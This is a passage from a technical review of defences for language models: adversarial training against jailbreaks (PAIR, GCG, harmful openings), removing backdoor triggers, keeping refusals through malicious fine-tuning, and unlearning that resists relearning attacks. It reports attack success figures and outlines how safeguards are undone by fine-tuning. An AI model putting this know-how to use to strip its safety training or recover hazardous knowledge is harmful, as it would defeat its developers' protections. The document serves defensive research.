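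This method falls between adding samples and changing the training procedure. As in adversarial training on images, it applies the ordinary weight update at a perturbed input, but no text corresponds to that input. It replaces the search for attack strings but still needs harmful prompts and refusals. The perturbations are also necessary, since fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO but without them did not improve robustness.

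R2D2 used about 166 million passes in total, 300 times as many as CAPO, which used about 553,000. The paper reports only 234,000 for CAT, but the batch size and number of updates it states imply at least 998,400.

CAT's protection against real text is surprising, because its perturbations are probably too small to turn one word's embedding into another's. They were limited to 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, whereas two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.4 times that length apart. Robustness to such small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to substituted or added words. Nevertheless, PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 10% of requests to a model trained with CAT and 40% of requests to a comparable model trained with R2D2. That test had only 40 requests, and PAIR still often succeeded against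 two of the other models trained with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on only four data points. Embedding attacks nevertheless remain attractive because they need little compute, which is the reason *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives for using them.

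Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the activations at several layers as well as the embeddings. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a perturbation there may imitate many wordings at once. The table shows, in percent, the success rates of three attacks on Llama-3-8B and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

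| Training | PAIR | Harmful opening | GCG | MMLU | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 63.9 | 1 |
| With perturbed embeddings and activations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 61.3 | 9 |

The perturbations reduced the success of every attack in the table but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On an older Llama model, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training. The difference in computing time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many GPU hours as the new method.

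Refusal training alone, without any recovery examples, greatly reduced the success of harmful openings. This is probably because its loss lowers the probability of every token in a harmful response given the tokens before it, including those after the opening. But this requires complete harmful responses as training data, which somebody also has to produce.

Perturbed activations are most useful when nobody knows which extra samples to add. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model behave harmfully. They scored responses with a separate model that rates safer ones higher. For one trigger, the average score rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 with the same training plus perturbed activations. Neither training run included the trigger. The trainers did need examples of harmful behaviour, so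 they had to know roughly what the backdoor did, though not what triggered it.

### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Recovery examples do not prevent a customer from undoing a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six updates raised the share of test requests it answered harmfully from 1.5% to 87.9%. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most.

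To prevent this, they changed the loss and kept the customer's data as they were. Let $R_t$ be the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to token $t$ of a training response, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. The new loss is

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\frac{R_t^{\beta_t}}{1+R_t^{\beta_t}} .$$

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for each token, multiplied by $2/(1+R_t^{\beta_t})$. At the start, every $R_t$ is 1, so the multiplier is also 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, the multiplier shrinks, at a speed that depends on $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.02 for $\beta_t=2$ and 0.89 for $\beta_t=0.1$. Training therefore almost stops changing the opening of the response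 but continues to change the probabilities of later tokens.

They also fine-tuned the model with recovery examples, so we can compare the two remedies and their combination. In all the runs in the table, the learning rate increases gradually over the first ten updates. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully after fine-tuning.

| Later fine-tuning data | Neither | Recovery examples | Constrained loss | Both |
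|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 89.4 | 51.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Examples of total obedience | 44.8 | 37.0 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger (tested with it) | 80.5 | 83.6 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Harmless summaries | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Against deliberately harmful data, the constrained loss is far more effective than recovery examples, which add little to it except in the second row. This is one of the clearest cases in which changing the procedure works better than adding samples. This is partly because the samples came first, so later training could overwrite what they taught, whereas the constraint applied during that training.

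On harmless data, much of the benefit comes from the gradual start. Without it, fine-tuning on summaries raised the harmful share to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 23.1% with the constrained loss. The constraint has no effect at the first update, when its multiplier is 1, so a large early step can damage the refusals before the constraint acts. But on a database-query task, the constrained loss reduced the harmful share from 15.4% to 2.0% even without a gradual start.

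The constraint also lowered accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, to 37.4% from 41.6% for the ordinary loss with the same gradual start. Constraining every token as strongly as those near the beginning kept the harmful share at 0.5% on the harmful data but reduced mathematics accuracy to 2.1%.

The constrained loss protects a model only if the developer controls the later training. Qi and colleagues suggest it for services that fine-tune a model on a customer's data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. The constrained loss also does not help against jailbreaks, since it preserves the original model's behaviour, including its dependence on the opening words.

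### Making unlearning last

For models whose weights are public, a defence has to be in place before release. One option is unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject while preserving the rest. A typical method trains the model to assign lower probability to the text in a forget set, and trains it normally on a retain set. An attacker may then restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set.

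Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use SAM to make unlearning more durable:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(w+\Delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(w).$$

SAM suits this threat better than attacks on images, because here the attacker changes the weights. It also uses the same forget and retain sets, so it changes only the training procedure. Fan and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The table gives accuracy in percent, where lower is better and random guessing scores 25. In the last column, the attacker trains on the same 20 samples three times.

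| Unlearning | No attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| With random weight noise | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

Sheshadri and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.5% for the same model before unlearning. Relative to that baseline, relearning with 20 samples restored almost half of the lost accuracy after standard unlearning but only about a tenth after unlearning with SAM. With 60 samples, it restored about 100% after standard unlearning and about 80% with SAM. SAM therefore delays relearning more than it prevents it. Accuracy on MMLU was only slightly lower with SAM (42%) than without it (44%).

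A larger $\rho$ does not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues used $\rho=0.01$ and found that 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. An attacker who fine-tunes a model is not limited to weight changes of that size.

Perturbing activations during unlearning helped to a similar degree. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained their unlearned models repeatedly on two samples. On average, the retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with perturbed activations.

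Later work gives reason to doubt that such gains would survive a determined attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods over a range of learning rates. Some slowed relearning at low rates, but none prevented it once the attacker tried enough rates. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the attacker's choice of optimiser mattered more than the learning rate, and three of five settings failed as attacks. Some models looked robust when the attacker had only retained data but recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had forget data. A defence tested against one fixed attack can therefore look much stronger than it is, as happened with gradient masking in image classifiers.

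*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, and one of its six defences is unlearning with SAM. It adapts the method, originally used to remove biological knowledge, to preserve refusals, so it does not directly retest the models that Fan and colleagues trained. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes SAM and similar remedies as largely empirical, because it remains unclear why unlearned models recover forgotten knowledge so easily. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities.

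Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does not guarantee durability either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs an example of a model that never trained on a dataset but gains the corresponding capability after a single step of fine-tuning. A guarantee would also require limits on how the model's weights respond to further training.

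If the developer runs the fine-tuning, a simpler option is to reapply the unlearning update afterwards. The unlearning method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) does not withstand full fine-tuning, but applying the same weight change again preserves the unlearning.
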